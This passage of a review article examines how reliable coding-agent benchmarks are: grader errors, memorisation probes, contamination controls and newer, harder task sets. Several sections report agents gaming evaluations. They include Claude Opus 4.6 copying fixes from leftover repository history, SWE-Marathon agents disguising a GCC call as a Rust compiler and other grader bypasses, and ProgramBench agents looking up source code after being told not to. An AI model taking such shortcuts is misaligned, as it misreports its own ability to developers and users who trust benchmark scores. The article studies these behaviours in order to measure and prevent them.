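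Most of these audits rely on language models, so their results depend on the models' accuracy. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) describe an auditing agent that they ran on 168 benchmarks. It reported major issues in 14.1% of 5,041 coding tasks, and it flagged both pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 without access to OpenAI's post. They also tested it on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks whose maintainers had separately repaired 21 problems. Under strict matching, the agent found 14 of the 21, and 58% of its findings corresponded to a repair, although some of the others were real problems that the maintainers had missed. An agent like this is useful for deciding which tasks to read first, but the number of tasks it flags shouldn't be taken as the number that are broken.

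### How much strict and lenient tests move the scores

SWE-bench's tests are weak partly because the grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, as *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, points out. A patch can break something that those files don't cover and still pass.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *SWE-ABS* by adding tests. They first had a language model write tests for lines of code that were connected to the fix but that no test ran. They then had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added new tests to reject those patches. In one task, Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so it let through 25 patches that would have failed on a numeric one.

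The stronger tests rejected about one in five (2,184 of 11,041) of the top 30 agents' patches that had passed Verified. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of those rejections may be unfair, since the model could see the reference solution when it wrote the new tests. Yu and colleagues included a step to loosen any test that depended too closely on that solution, but it won't catch every such test.

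In a smaller study, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) avoids the problem by attacking the existing tests instead of adding to them. Rajan found an incorrect patch that passed the tests in 28.5% of the 49 Verified tasks examined. Among tasks that people had rated equally difficult, models scored about 14 points higher on the ones with weak tests. Lenient grading may explain the gap, but the weakly tested tasks could also be easier in ways the difficulty ratings missed.

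To estimate how often tests rejected correct patches, Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests they had flagged and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests of the fix itself. This time, 61% passed. If all the patches that passed were correct, a typical top-30 agent would gain 45 tasks, or 9 points, and the largest gain would be 60 tasks, or 12 points. These are upper limits, because any weakened test will let some bad patches through. When the researchers forced a model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Five tasks accounted for most of those passes. The researchers examined patches from all five and found that in four of the tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

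Strict tests may lower some leading agents' scores by as much as 12 points, while lenient tests may raise scores by about 15 points on average, based on the drop that Yu and colleagues measured. The two errors partly cancel in the total but fall on different tasks, so a score of 75% could be close to an agent's true rate even though the grader is wrong about many individual solutions. Both studies also report that nearly every leading agent changes rank after regrading. Liu and colleagues had already found neighbouring entries to be statistically tied, so these changes are less dramatic than they sound.

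### Datacurve's audit, and an audit of Datacurve

Datacurve published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026, together with its own benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's grader accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The corresponding rates for DeepSWE's grader were 0.3% and 1.1%.

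As VentureBeat words them, these are conditional rates, and the 24% is a share of correct solutions. Datacurve's website says only that the graders "produced 8% false positives and 25% false negatives", which could also mean shares of all attempts. The difference is large. Suppose that, of all attempts, 60% passed, 8.5% were wrong but accepted, and 24% were correct but rejected. Then 75.5% of attempts were correct, and the grader rejected 32% of the correct solutions and accepted 35% of the wrong ones.

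As the grading-error formula showed, the conditional rates can't hold for the model that later scored 80.3% on Pro. The other reading can't hold either, because it would make 24% of that model's attempts false fails, and fewer than 20% failed at all. The rates may be right for the weaker mix of models that Datacurve tested. Datacurve's judge may also have approved wrong patches, which count as false fails when the grader correctly rejects them.

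Datacurve has a commercial interest in the audit's result. It was promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE, as a rival to Pro, and it also builds training data for coding models, according to a conference site's account of a company talk (AI Engineer, 2026). OpenAI's later review supports the audit's general finding that Pro often rejects correct work, but the near-zero error rates for DeepSWE come from Datacurve itself.

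An outsider checked DeepSWE within five days of its release. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran each of the 113 reference solutions through its own grader, which took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. At first all 113 failed because the machine lacked software the harness needed. After Kim fixed this, four still failed, and they kept failing when Kim reran each one alone. The cause could have been a broken task, a test that gives inconsistent results, or a change in outside software the task depends on.

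Four tasks out of 113 is compatible with Datacurve's 1.1%, because a random sample of 30 tasks would miss all four more than a quarter of the time. But it suggests that Datacurve skipped a check that takes very little effort, or that the tasks stopped working soon after the check.

In June, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) announced that Datacurve had removed unreliable tests, fixed problems caused by changing dependencies and moved grading into a clean container separate from the agent's. Of the ten model configurations that ran on both versions, eight had their scores change by less than four points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash gained nine, rising from 28% to 37%.

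### Vetting tasks before release, and repairing them afterwards

*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, COLM 2026) started with 29,782 candidate code changes from GitHub and kept 170 after careful review. The tasks are refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, in seven programming languages. The reference solutions change 11.5 files on average. The largest task, in NASA's flight software, involves 244 files including tests.

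Original descriptions of such changes can be as short as "refactor auth module", so experts rewrote each one with help from a language model. They also removed tests that were too narrow or too wide, and reviewers then made a final check that the description, the tests and the reference solution agreed. GPT-5.2 had the best result, 41.2%, in a full-featured harness, and scored 21.8% in a minimal one. The models tested came out in late 2025 and early 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of how hard the benchmark is for current models.

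The low scores don't show that the review worked, because a benchmark full of unfair tests would produce low scores too. Shi and colleagues found that agents tended to edit the central files and leave some of the others untouched, which suggests that the agents really did fail. A stronger check would be to have a programmer who hasn't seen the reference solution do the task from the description alone.

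*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Agents flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks in the last round of audits, and 23 engineers then spent 404 hours reviewing the flags. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks outright. Where an instruction left out something that the tests required, they added it to the instruction. They didn't change tests to suit the instructions, and they discarded tasks whose tests were at fault. For each repair, a second engineer wrote a solution from the new text without having seen the original task or the reference solution. Scale AI kept the repair only if that solution passed the tests.

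Scale AI repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of Pro. For 223 of the tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often just to run fewer irrelevant tests, so the 66% doesn't measure how much of the benchmark was broken in OpenAI's sense. The closest match to OpenAI's strict and underspecified tasks is the group of 141 tasks (19%) with unstated requirements.

Repairs to the instructions show that some failures had little to do with ability. One task asks for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. The original instructions required exact names, so agents reported "Sample.app", but the test checked for "Sample". No agent had passed, but all five systems in the comparison did after the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending. Dan and colleagues examined 27 repaired instructions. Of these, 18 belonged to tasks that every earlier configuration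 had failed, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing four. Part of that score may come from memorization, since the tasks and their fixes were public before the models were trained, and part from the instructions, which are now more detailed. The cleaned set still separates weaker systems, whose scores go as low as 87.2%. Scale AI also selected 51 harder tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but these don't separate the top four systems either.

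## Tests for memorised tasks and for shortcuts

A researcher can show fairly easily that a model remembers a task by getting it to write down part of the fix that isn't in the prompt. Working out how many points memory added to the model's score is much harder, because the model may remember the fix for a bug it could have fixed anyway.

### Asking models for the answer

In a contamination probe published in February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each Verified task. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, reference solution and tests, then had 15 turns to draw details of the task out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It could change its questions and the other model's instructions, and write the opening words of the reply for that model to continue. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared,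 from "none" to "strong", and GPT-5 adjusted its approach.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks, as Gemini did with the username fix. GPT-5.2 received the ID of another Django task and a hint that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and method and wrote the two lines the human fix added, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. OpenAI calls this the exact reference solution, but GPT-5.2 placed the lines too early in the method, before Django looks for a username stored under another name. Its version would refuse valid logins on a site whose code passes an email address instead of a username.

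Claude Opus 4.5 answered a question about Astropy, an astronomy library, by naming the file and method and quoting a comment and the code beneath it word for word. This doesn't prove that Claude had seen the benchmark or the human-written fix. The fix deleted the quoted lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before anyone wrote it, and Claude could have learned them there.

The clearest sign that a model can pass a task from memory comes from GPT-5.2's ordinary attempt at django-14725, whose tests require a parameter named `edit_only`. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes and wrote in its reasoning that it was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add it in version 4.1. If the model passed all 31 of the nearly impossible tasks only because of memory, memory added 6.2 points to its score. The true figure could be lower, since some of the passes may have been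 guesses.

An obvious weakness of the probe is that GPT-5, which asked the questions, had the answer and could have let part of the fix slip into a question, then received it back as a "memory". OpenAI therefore had a second model check each strong case for leaks, and its staff read the strong examples that it published. The published prompts give little away, but this check doesn't rule out good guesses. Over 15 turns, a series of harmless hints can steer a competent programmer towards the right fix. Asking the same questions about tasks newer than the models would show how often that happens, because the models could not have memorised those fixes. OpenAI published neither such a comparison nor a count of affected tasks, so the probe shows that the models had seen some of the tasks but not how much this affected their scores.

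OpenAI also ran the probe on SWE-Bench Pro. It found fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete reference solution.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) limited what the questioner could leak. Human experts split each Verified task's description into pieces and revealed them one at a time, from broad to specific. The models saw no code, tests or reference solution. The experts then looked for correct details that hadn't yet appeared in the prompt. Every model gave such details on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled part of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The larger figure includes cases where a model named only an affected file or function, which someone who knows Django well might do without having seen the fix.

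Another approach is to ask for the same fix several times. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine Verified tasks in five separate sessions each, reasoning that a remembered patch would come out the same every time. On the two Django tasks from OpenAI's probe, all five patches for each task were identical, character for character. Claude wrote them within about six seconds, without visible analysis or seeing the repository, and they passed the tests. On the Astropy task, Claude analysed the problem first and its patches varied, so Song concluded that the task had been wrongly labelled as contaminated. That conclusion applies only to Opus 4.6, since OpenAI had tested Opus 4.5 and asked it to quote code, not to fix the bug.

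Identical patches can also mean that a task is easy. Most programmers would write the username fix the same way. Song chose comparison tasks that fewer than half of the leaderboard entries had solved, so they were probably harder and had more possible answers. Claude's patches that fitted code it hadn't been shown are better evidence of memory, though they could also come from knowing Django's source well.

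### Disguising the code

If a model relies on having seen a project before, it should do worse when the project looks unfamiliar. Liang and colleagues (2025) tested part of this in *SWE-Bench Illusion* by asking models to name the faulty file from the bug report alone. Song reports that the models were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% on tasks from other projects. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Liang and colleagues also found that models reproduced SWE-bench's reference solutions far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark. The reproduced solutions are more direct evidence that models remember the fixes, since the file-naming result could partly reflect how well known the projects are.

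File names also help a model that has not memorised the task. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-14B could pick the faulty file from 100 candidates found by a keyword search. Its accuracy on SWE-bench Lite fell from 62.3% to 42.0% when the researchers replaced the file paths with aliases. Memorisation may explain some of that fall, but any reader can tell from a path such as `django/contrib/auth/validators.py` where to look for a bug in username checks.

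Chen and colleagues disguised whole tasks. They reworded the bug report and renamed the project's files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered definitions within files and rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it did. A translator converted the names in the agent's commands back to the real ones, and the researchers ran the project's tests to confirm that the reordered and rewritten code still had the same bug and otherwise worked.

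The pass rate fell from 46.8% to 35.6% for GPT-5.4 mini, from 44.6% to 36.2% for GPT-5.1 and from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. It fell the most for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by 14.4 points, but Chen and colleagues ran that model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. They tested each change separately on three models. Renaming caused most of the drop, lowering the pass rate by 6.0 to 7.4 points by itself. Rewording the bug report lowered it by 2 points for one model and did not lower it for the other two.

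Most of the extra work went into finding the right code. On one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions in the original project and 217 in the disguised one, but submitted the same patch both times. In the disguised project, it could no longer use its knowledge of where things are in Django. Experienced Django developers legitimately use that knowledge too, so the fall in the pass rate doesn't measure remembered fixes.

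The disguise might also make any task harder. To check, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4 mini's release. The model solved 19 (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. On Verified, the disguise had removed about a quarter of the model's passes. The same loss here would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The number of actions the model took is more informative. It rose by 76% on Verified and by only 8% on the new tasks, so the disguise added more work where the model probably knew the code.

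### Comparing old tasks with new ones

If a model does worse on tasks from after its training cutoff (the date at which its training data ends), memory is one explanation, as in the early check by Jimenez and colleagues. But the later tasks may also be harder, so the comparison needs a second model whose exposure didn't change between the two periods:

memory effect ≈ (first model's old score − its new score) − (second model's old score − its new score)

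If the new tasks are simply harder, both models' scores should fall by similar amounts and the difference should be near zero.

In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) made comparisons by date a standard method for coding tests. They collected short problems from programming contests and recorded when each appeared. On problems from the contest site LeetCode, a DeepSeek base model's score fell from about 60% for those published in May 2023 to about 0% for those published in September, the month in which DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable fall, so the September problems can't have been that much harder for everyone. Scores on problems from another site, AtCoder, also stayed fairly stable. DeepSeek had probably trained on LeetCode problems, and memory probably accounted for most of the score.

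Few later results are as clear. Mistral's Codestral model scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on those from February onwards. Without a second model's scores for the same two periods, we can't tell how much of the 8-point gap is due to memorisation.

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, extended the method to coding agents. Their software continually turns new GitHub issues into tasks, and their leaderboard marks any result that includes issues older than the model's release. They run every model five times in the same simple harness. DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved 39.7% of Verified but only 21.3% of tasks from March and April 2025. The figures were 18.1% and 11.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 11.3% and 9.3% for Qwen2.5-72B.

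These gaps are too large for memorisation alone to explain. People had screened Verified for unfair tasks, while Badertdinov and colleagues relied on automatic checks and acknowledge that some of their tasks may be unsolvable from the description. Comparing two periods within SWE-rebench avoids this difference in screening. DeepSeek-V3-0324's score hardly changed between January and March–April 2025, going from 21.7% to 21.3%. GPT-4.1 had the only notable fall, from 31.1% to 26.7%, which could easily be due to chance because the two batches together had at most 294 tasks.

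The results from Chen and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the choice of tasks affects scores. GPT-5.4 mini scored 46.8% on Verified and 17.3% on the 110 new tasks, a gap of nearly 30 points. Disguising the Verified tasks reduced that gap by 11 points. If the disguise removed all the benefit of having seen the projects, the remaining 18 points must come from differences between the tasks, such as difficulty and faulty tests. Some of the benefit may have remained, since a model could still recognise a bug by its logic.

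Recent SWE-rebench scores are much higher, but the batches are small. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% of 57 new tasks in the February 2026 update, and GPT-5.2 at medium effort solved 64.4%. Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8% on Verified that month. Only 4.4 points separated the top six models, less than the standard error of about 6 points for one score on 57 tasks. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) describes the next update, which combined March, April and part of May into 110 Python tasks. That reduces the standard error to about 4.5 points, which is still too large to rank models with similar scores. A test that relies on new tasks also has to keep replacing them, since later models may be trained on each batch.

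### Leaving out tasks the model has probably seen

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to find the old tasks that a model hadn't seen, instead of collecting new ones. To test whether the model's training data included a project, they gave the model the beginning of a distinctive piece of code that the project repeats and checked whether it could supply a rare word that came next. Enough exact matches would be unlikely by chance. They then checked whether each fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. They counted a task as contaminated if both were true.

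On three open models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen tasks well. For every closed model, it classified all of the benchmark's projects as part of the training data. The second step therefore determined which Verified tasks to drop, and it depends only on the code's history, not on what the model recalls.

Without the dropped tasks, the scores of the top ten Verified submissions fell by 5 to 12% of their original value. For the best submissions using older models, the fall was as large as 42.5%, and Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalise better. The scores also fell partly because the remaining tasks are harder. Tasks that would take a person one to four hours make up 8% of Verified but 14% of the 174 tasks left for Claude 4. The last column below corrects for this by taking each model's full-set pass rate at each difficulty level and applying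 it to the remaining tasks.

| Model (release) | All 500 tasks | Fix probably unseen | Expected from difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 47.2% | 33.3% | 44.1% |
| Doubao-Seed (May 2025) | 78.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 71.8% | 64.4% | 68.7% |

After the correction, about 7 points are left unexplained for GPT-4, 11 for GPT-4o, 4 for GPT-5 and fewer than 2 for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed. Chance could move each figure by 3 or 4 points. The fall from GPT-4o to the 2025 models supports the view that memory adds less to the scores of stronger models, which can solve more of the tasks without it. The paper's more striking finding, a relative drop of over 20% on the one-to-four-hour tasks, is based on few tasks. Doubao-Seed solved 19 of all 42 and 9 of the 25 that remained, and two more passes among those 25 would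 have almost closed the gap.

The method could err in either direction. A fix that developers later replaced may belong to a difficult part of the code, which would make the supposedly unseen tasks harder in ways the time estimates don't reflect. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't cover discussions of a bug or training on a project's full history. A model that learned a fix from those sources would still have an advantage on the tasks they kept.

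Developers can check for memorisation better than outsiders can, because they have the training data and can run as many tests on the model as they like. Two launch announcements in April 2026 mentioned memorisation. Ganhotra quotes the note beside GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score: "labs have noted evidence of memorization". In a footnote to the Claude Opus 4.7 announcement, Anthropic reports that its memorisation screens flagged some of the problems in Verified, Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. Ganhotra objects that the companies know enough to add footnotes but keep publishing the scores.

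Anthropic went further than a warning and left the flagged tasks out of its headline numbers, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a benchmark with several kinds of coding work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* gives Opus 4.7's score on Pro as 64.3%, compared with 53.4% for Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for GPT-5.4. On the full public set, the 10.9-point lead over Opus 4.6 is about 80 tasks. Leaving out the flagged tasks is a serious reply to the charge that memory produced Anthropic's lead, because if both Claude models face the same reduced set and the newer one stays ahead, memory of those tasks can't be the reason.

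The lead over the older model is also easier to defend than the score itself, because memory that both models share raises both scores and may leave the gap unchanged. But the strength of the reply depends on how the screen works. A screen that flags only patches close to the reference solution will miss a model that remembers the idea of a fix and writes it differently, and will wrongly flag easy tasks with one natural answer. Outsiders could judge the screen if Anthropic published the flagged tasks, the threshold for flagging them and each model's score with and without them. Ganhotra proposes a similar rule for all leaderboards, with leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

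*SWE Atlas* checked its refactoring tasks for memorisation by comparing passing patches with the reference solutions. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average overlap was 0.10 for Opus 4.7 and 0.08 for GPT-5.4. This is good evidence against word-for-word copying, but it doesn't rule out that a model remembered which files to change or how the original developers had arranged the new code.

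### Fixes left where the agent can find them

An agent can also copy a fix it never saw in training if the benchmark's maintainers leave the project's later history in the agent's working environment. Song notes that users had reported such a leak in the original SWE-bench.

The same problem turned up in SWE-Bench Pro. Morph (2026), a company that sells tools for coding agents, describes a March 2026 report to the maintainers of mini-swe-agent, a simple harness. The person who filed it had run Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 Pro tasks and found that the model used the history to get the solution on 21% of them. The older harness SWE-agent had left the history folder out of its file listings, so agents didn't learn it was there. The maintainers of mini-swe-agent closed the report six days later.

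The 21% is the rate at which Claude copied. Copying added between 0 and 21 points to its score, depending on how many of those tasks it would have solved anyway. Running the same tasks again without the later history would show the actual gain. The effect on the public leaderboard remains unknown. Morph found in September 2026 that the top three entries on Scale AI's public set had used mini-swe-agent, and that Scale AI hadn't published whether those runs came before or after the repair.

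Removing the later history is safer than hiding it, since an agent may find a hidden folder. The maintainer has to delete every branch, tag and log entry that leads to a later version, as Song did before each session. Cutting the network connection as well, as Epoch AI does, isn't always possible, and some agents in *SWE Atlas* needed internet access to run on cloud machines. The low overlap with the reference solutions is also some evidence that these agents didn't look up the fix and paste it in, since that would have produced a close match.

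Shortcuts are easier to count than memorised fixes because the harness can record every command, which lets a reviewer find the runs in which an agent opened a later version of the code. A memorised fix may leave no sign except the patch. One case on Scale AI's public tracker shows how much such a review can matter. Morph reports that in September 2026 someone who had submitted a result of 570 out of 731 (78%) on SWE-Bench Pro asked Scale AI not to publish it. The submitter explained that the run had allowed outside material, that seven patches came after earlier failures on the same tasks, and that 371 of the results contained traces of later public code or the public tests.

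## Harder tasks: original, longer or open-ended

Old bug fixes make convenient test tasks, but their answers are public and most of the fixes are small. Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks that avoid one or both problems. Some wrote new tasks, some asked agents to write whole programs, and some scored agents against an opponent instead of a fixed list of tests.

### New tasks in existing projects

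Datacurve's DeepSWE, released in May 2026, has 113 new tasks written for 91 open-source repositories rather than taken from their past pull requests. Engineers wrote the tasks, many of them for projects they maintain or regularly contribute to, according to AI Engineer's account of a talk by James Shi of Datacurve. The solutions never became part of the projects, as Epoch AI notes, so a model can't have learned them from a project's code, and an agent can't find them in the project's later history.

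The prompts average 2,158 characters, about half the length of those in SWE-Bench Pro, but the reference solutions average 668 lines, about five times as many as in SWE-Bench Pro. The agent has to work out for itself which files to change, and its solutions change seven on average.

DeepSWE's graders check what the code does, regardless of how the agent organised it. In an invented example from AI Engineer, the agent must write a function that runs hooks (pieces of code that a program calls at set moments), both ordinary ones and slow ones that finish later. The tests give the function one of each and check that it waits for the slow one. They call only that function, so they can't fail an agent for naming a helper differently, as the Pylint test did with `get_annotation`. The tests do catch unfinished work. Shi reported that Claude models left out part of a multi-part request in about two-thirds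 of the runs his team examined.

Early scores varied widely. DeepLearning.AI's *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* gives 70% for GPT-5.5, 58% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5% for Gemini 3 Flash. But the best model's starting score of 70% left limited room for improvement. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 74.1% on version 1.1, and five other models scored between 67.4% and 73.0%, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). The top score had hardly moved in almost four months, and some of the change may be chance. GPT-5.5 scored 67%, plus or minus 6 points, when Datacurve tested it on version 1.1 in June.

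DeepSWE's tasks were original, but the best agents still didn't find them especially hard. Its early scores were easier to trust, though, because there was no published fix for a model to have memorized. A score of 70% on such tasks is good evidence that agents can make fairly large changes to unfamiliar code.

That protection weakens with time. Datacurve distributes DeepSWE through Harbor Hub, a site for sharing benchmarks, and its listing there shows that each task's folder contains the instructions, hidden tests and reference solution. The harness hides the solution from the agent, but anyone can download it. *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, a public website, also describes all 113 tasks. If a model was trained on data from after May 2026, its DeepSWE score needs the same checks for memorisation as a score on any other public benchmark.

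### What a nearly full test concealed

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark developed jointly by Stanford University and the Laude Institute, have replaced its task set twice. The first version appeared in May 2025 with 80 tasks, some of which proved unreliable. One required downloading a YouTube video, and Terminal-Bench (2025) explains that YouTube's changing anti-bot defences could break a solution overnight.

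Version 2.0 followed in November 2025 with 89 harder tasks. Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the project, says the aim is to keep the best models below 50%. Merrill, Shaw and colleagues (2026) reported scores below 65% in their paper on that version.

Repairs then made the benchmark easier. For version 2.1, released in May 2026, the maintainers fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) lists nine that relied on outside software or services that had since changed, and eight that gave agents too little computing power or time. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. One task's instructions called for a database query in PostgreSQL, but its tests were written for the output of Spark SQL, a different system. After the fixes, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose by 12.1 points, and every task was solved by at least one agent.

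By September, six models were scoring between 88% and 93% on version 2.1. Cognition published their scores on it beside their scores on version 4, which has mostly different and harder tasks:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
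| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |

Scores on the older test span 4.5 points, or four tasks out of 89. A buyer who looked only at that column might reasonably choose the cheapest model. On the newer test, GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many tasks as SWE-2, which had the highest score on the older one. SWE-2 is Cognition's own model, so the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate this gap.

SWE-2's 2.9-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on the older test could easily be due to chance. If each score came from one run, the standard error of that lead would be 4.2 points. On the same assumption, GPT-6 Astra's 30.6-point lead on version 4 would be 3.7 times its standard error, even though version 4 has only 66 tasks.

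Harder tasks alone would spread the scores somewhat. Terminal-Bench allows a cleaner comparison because Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 ran in the same harness. They scored 83.8% and 78.9% on version 2.1, and 33.8% and 21.1% on version 3.0. If all the tasks within a version were equally difficult, the Rasch model would place the two 0.32 units apart in ability on version 2.1 and 0.65 on version 3.0. If each model had a single ability, that distance should be the same on both versions. The difference could come from chance or from tasks of very uneven difficulty, but the new tasks may also require skills in which the two models differ more.

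Version 3.0, released in July 2026, has 74 tasks in seven domains. Some need graphics processors or a network of several machines, and agents have to produce circuit designs, formal proofs, engineering drawings and musical scores as well as code. Before accepting a task, the maintainers tested it with the reference solution, several strong agents and an agent that tried to cheat. The best model at launch, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 34.4%. Because the tasks are so varied, a large gap between two models' scores does not necessarily mean an equally large gap in ordinary programming.

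Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench came a month later and is mostly a repaired version of 3.0. The maintainers removed eight tasks and fixed 19. They say they removed two of the eight because every model in the latest generation had solved them in all five attempts, and another two because solutions had become public. They also gave agents eight hours for each task, after finding that tight limits on time and computing power had added noise.

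Users can now see from the version number what they have to redo. If the first number changes, they have to run the agents again. A change in the second number means that the maintainers altered only the graders, so the old outputs need regrading. Version 4.1, for example, has the same 66 tasks and updated graders. Old outputs can be regraded because the harness saves each agent's output and grades it in a separate container.

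The repairs can't account for much of the rise in scores since July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% on version 3.0 and 37.3% on version 4 in Cognition's table. By the start of December, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* listed Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, about twice the best score of five months earlier. Kimi K3 had scored 21.5% in September. That 46-point gain within one model family could reflect a real advance, a better harness, or training on these tasks, which anyone can download, or on similar ones.

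### Weeks of work in one attempt

Most Terminal-Bench tasks are still single jobs. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 whole projects that they estimate would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One is to write a C compiler in Rust, and another is to build a working copy of the chat program Slack. Agents have two to ten hours per project. An average attempt processes 27.2 million tokens, of which the model writes only about 0.5%. Most of the rest is earlier text that the harness resends to the model at every step.

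AI Engineer's *SWE-Marathon* (2026), an account of a talk by Desai, reports that the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, passed 26% of its 100 attempts. Those attempts were five tries at each of 20 tasks, so the score is less precise than one from 100 independent attempts. The standard error would be 4.4 points if all the attempts were independent, but 9.8 points if the five tries at each task always had the same result.

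Projects of this size need several kinds of grading. For the Slack copy, 143 automated tests check the server. A second agent then opens the program in a browser, logs in, creates channels and posts messages. The lower of the two results counts, so a program with a working server but an unusable interface fails.

Long attempts also give agents time to look for shortcuts. Desai and colleagues found at least one suspicious action in 13.8% of 1,300 attempts, and in 10.2% the submitted work contained a way around the grader. In the compiler task, Gemini wrote a Rust program that secretly called GCC, an existing C compiler. The program's output was correct, but the grader had recorded which other programs it started and gave it no credit. Such a bypass appeared in 26% of attempts by GPT-5.5 and 0.5% of those by Claude Opus 4.7.

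The researchers identified 132 bypasses, none of which earned a pass. They acknowledge that their audit would miss a shortcut that left no trace, so this result shows only that the graders stopped the bypasses the audit found. A grader that compared only the compiler's output could have accepted Gemini's program.

The low scores have more than one cause. Desai and colleagues classified 526 failures from part of the benchmark. In 42%, the agent submitted code that didn't work, in 31% it ran out of time, and in 15% it took a shortcut. The agents didn't know their time limits, and some might have planned better if they had. Using more tokens wasn't associated with success. Within each task, the attempts that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for those that used the most. One agent repeated the same action 877 times in a row. That looks like a weakness in sustained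 work that more time alone probably wouldn't fix.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of long task. The agent receives a finished program and its documentation, but no source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. It can use any programming language and run the original as often as it likes, but it can't read the program file or use the internet. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which converts video, and the database SQLite.

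To make the tests, Yang and colleagues had an agent try inputs on each original program and record what happened. This produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. A solution must pass every test for its task. At the benchmark's launch in May 2026, none of nine models solved a single task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on six tasks (3%).

Part of that difficulty comes from the scoring rule, which requires a copy to pass every test. If an agent had a 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, and the results were independent, it would pass them all 0.04% of the time. With a 99.9% chance per test, it would pass them all 46% of the time. Real test results are not independent, but the calculation shows how close to perfect a copy has to be. Because models that all score zero can't be ranked, Yang and colleagues also report the share of tests passed, though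 they warn that one failed test may reveal a basic flaw.

It is also uncertain whether agents can reach 100%. The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, so it could find behaviour that an agent without the code wouldn't think to try. Yang and colleagues reply that the solving agent can run any command on the original program and see the expected result. They also found no test that used an undocumented option. But the solving agent still has to think of the right inputs, and a program such as FFmpeg accepts an enormous number of possible inputs.

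All 200 programs are open source, so models may remember parts of them. Yang and colleagues tested this by requiring agents to use a different programming language from the original. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but rose by 4.2 points for all three GPT models, so memory of the original code didn't clearly help every model. When the researchers allowed internet access but told agents not to cheat, model judges flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts and 21% of Opus 4.6's, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed, which is one reason Yang and colleagues blocked internet access completely. Terminal-Bench's maintainers allow internet access and report that a simple instruction not to look up solutions is "surprisingly effective". Their tasks were newer, so searching may have turned up less.

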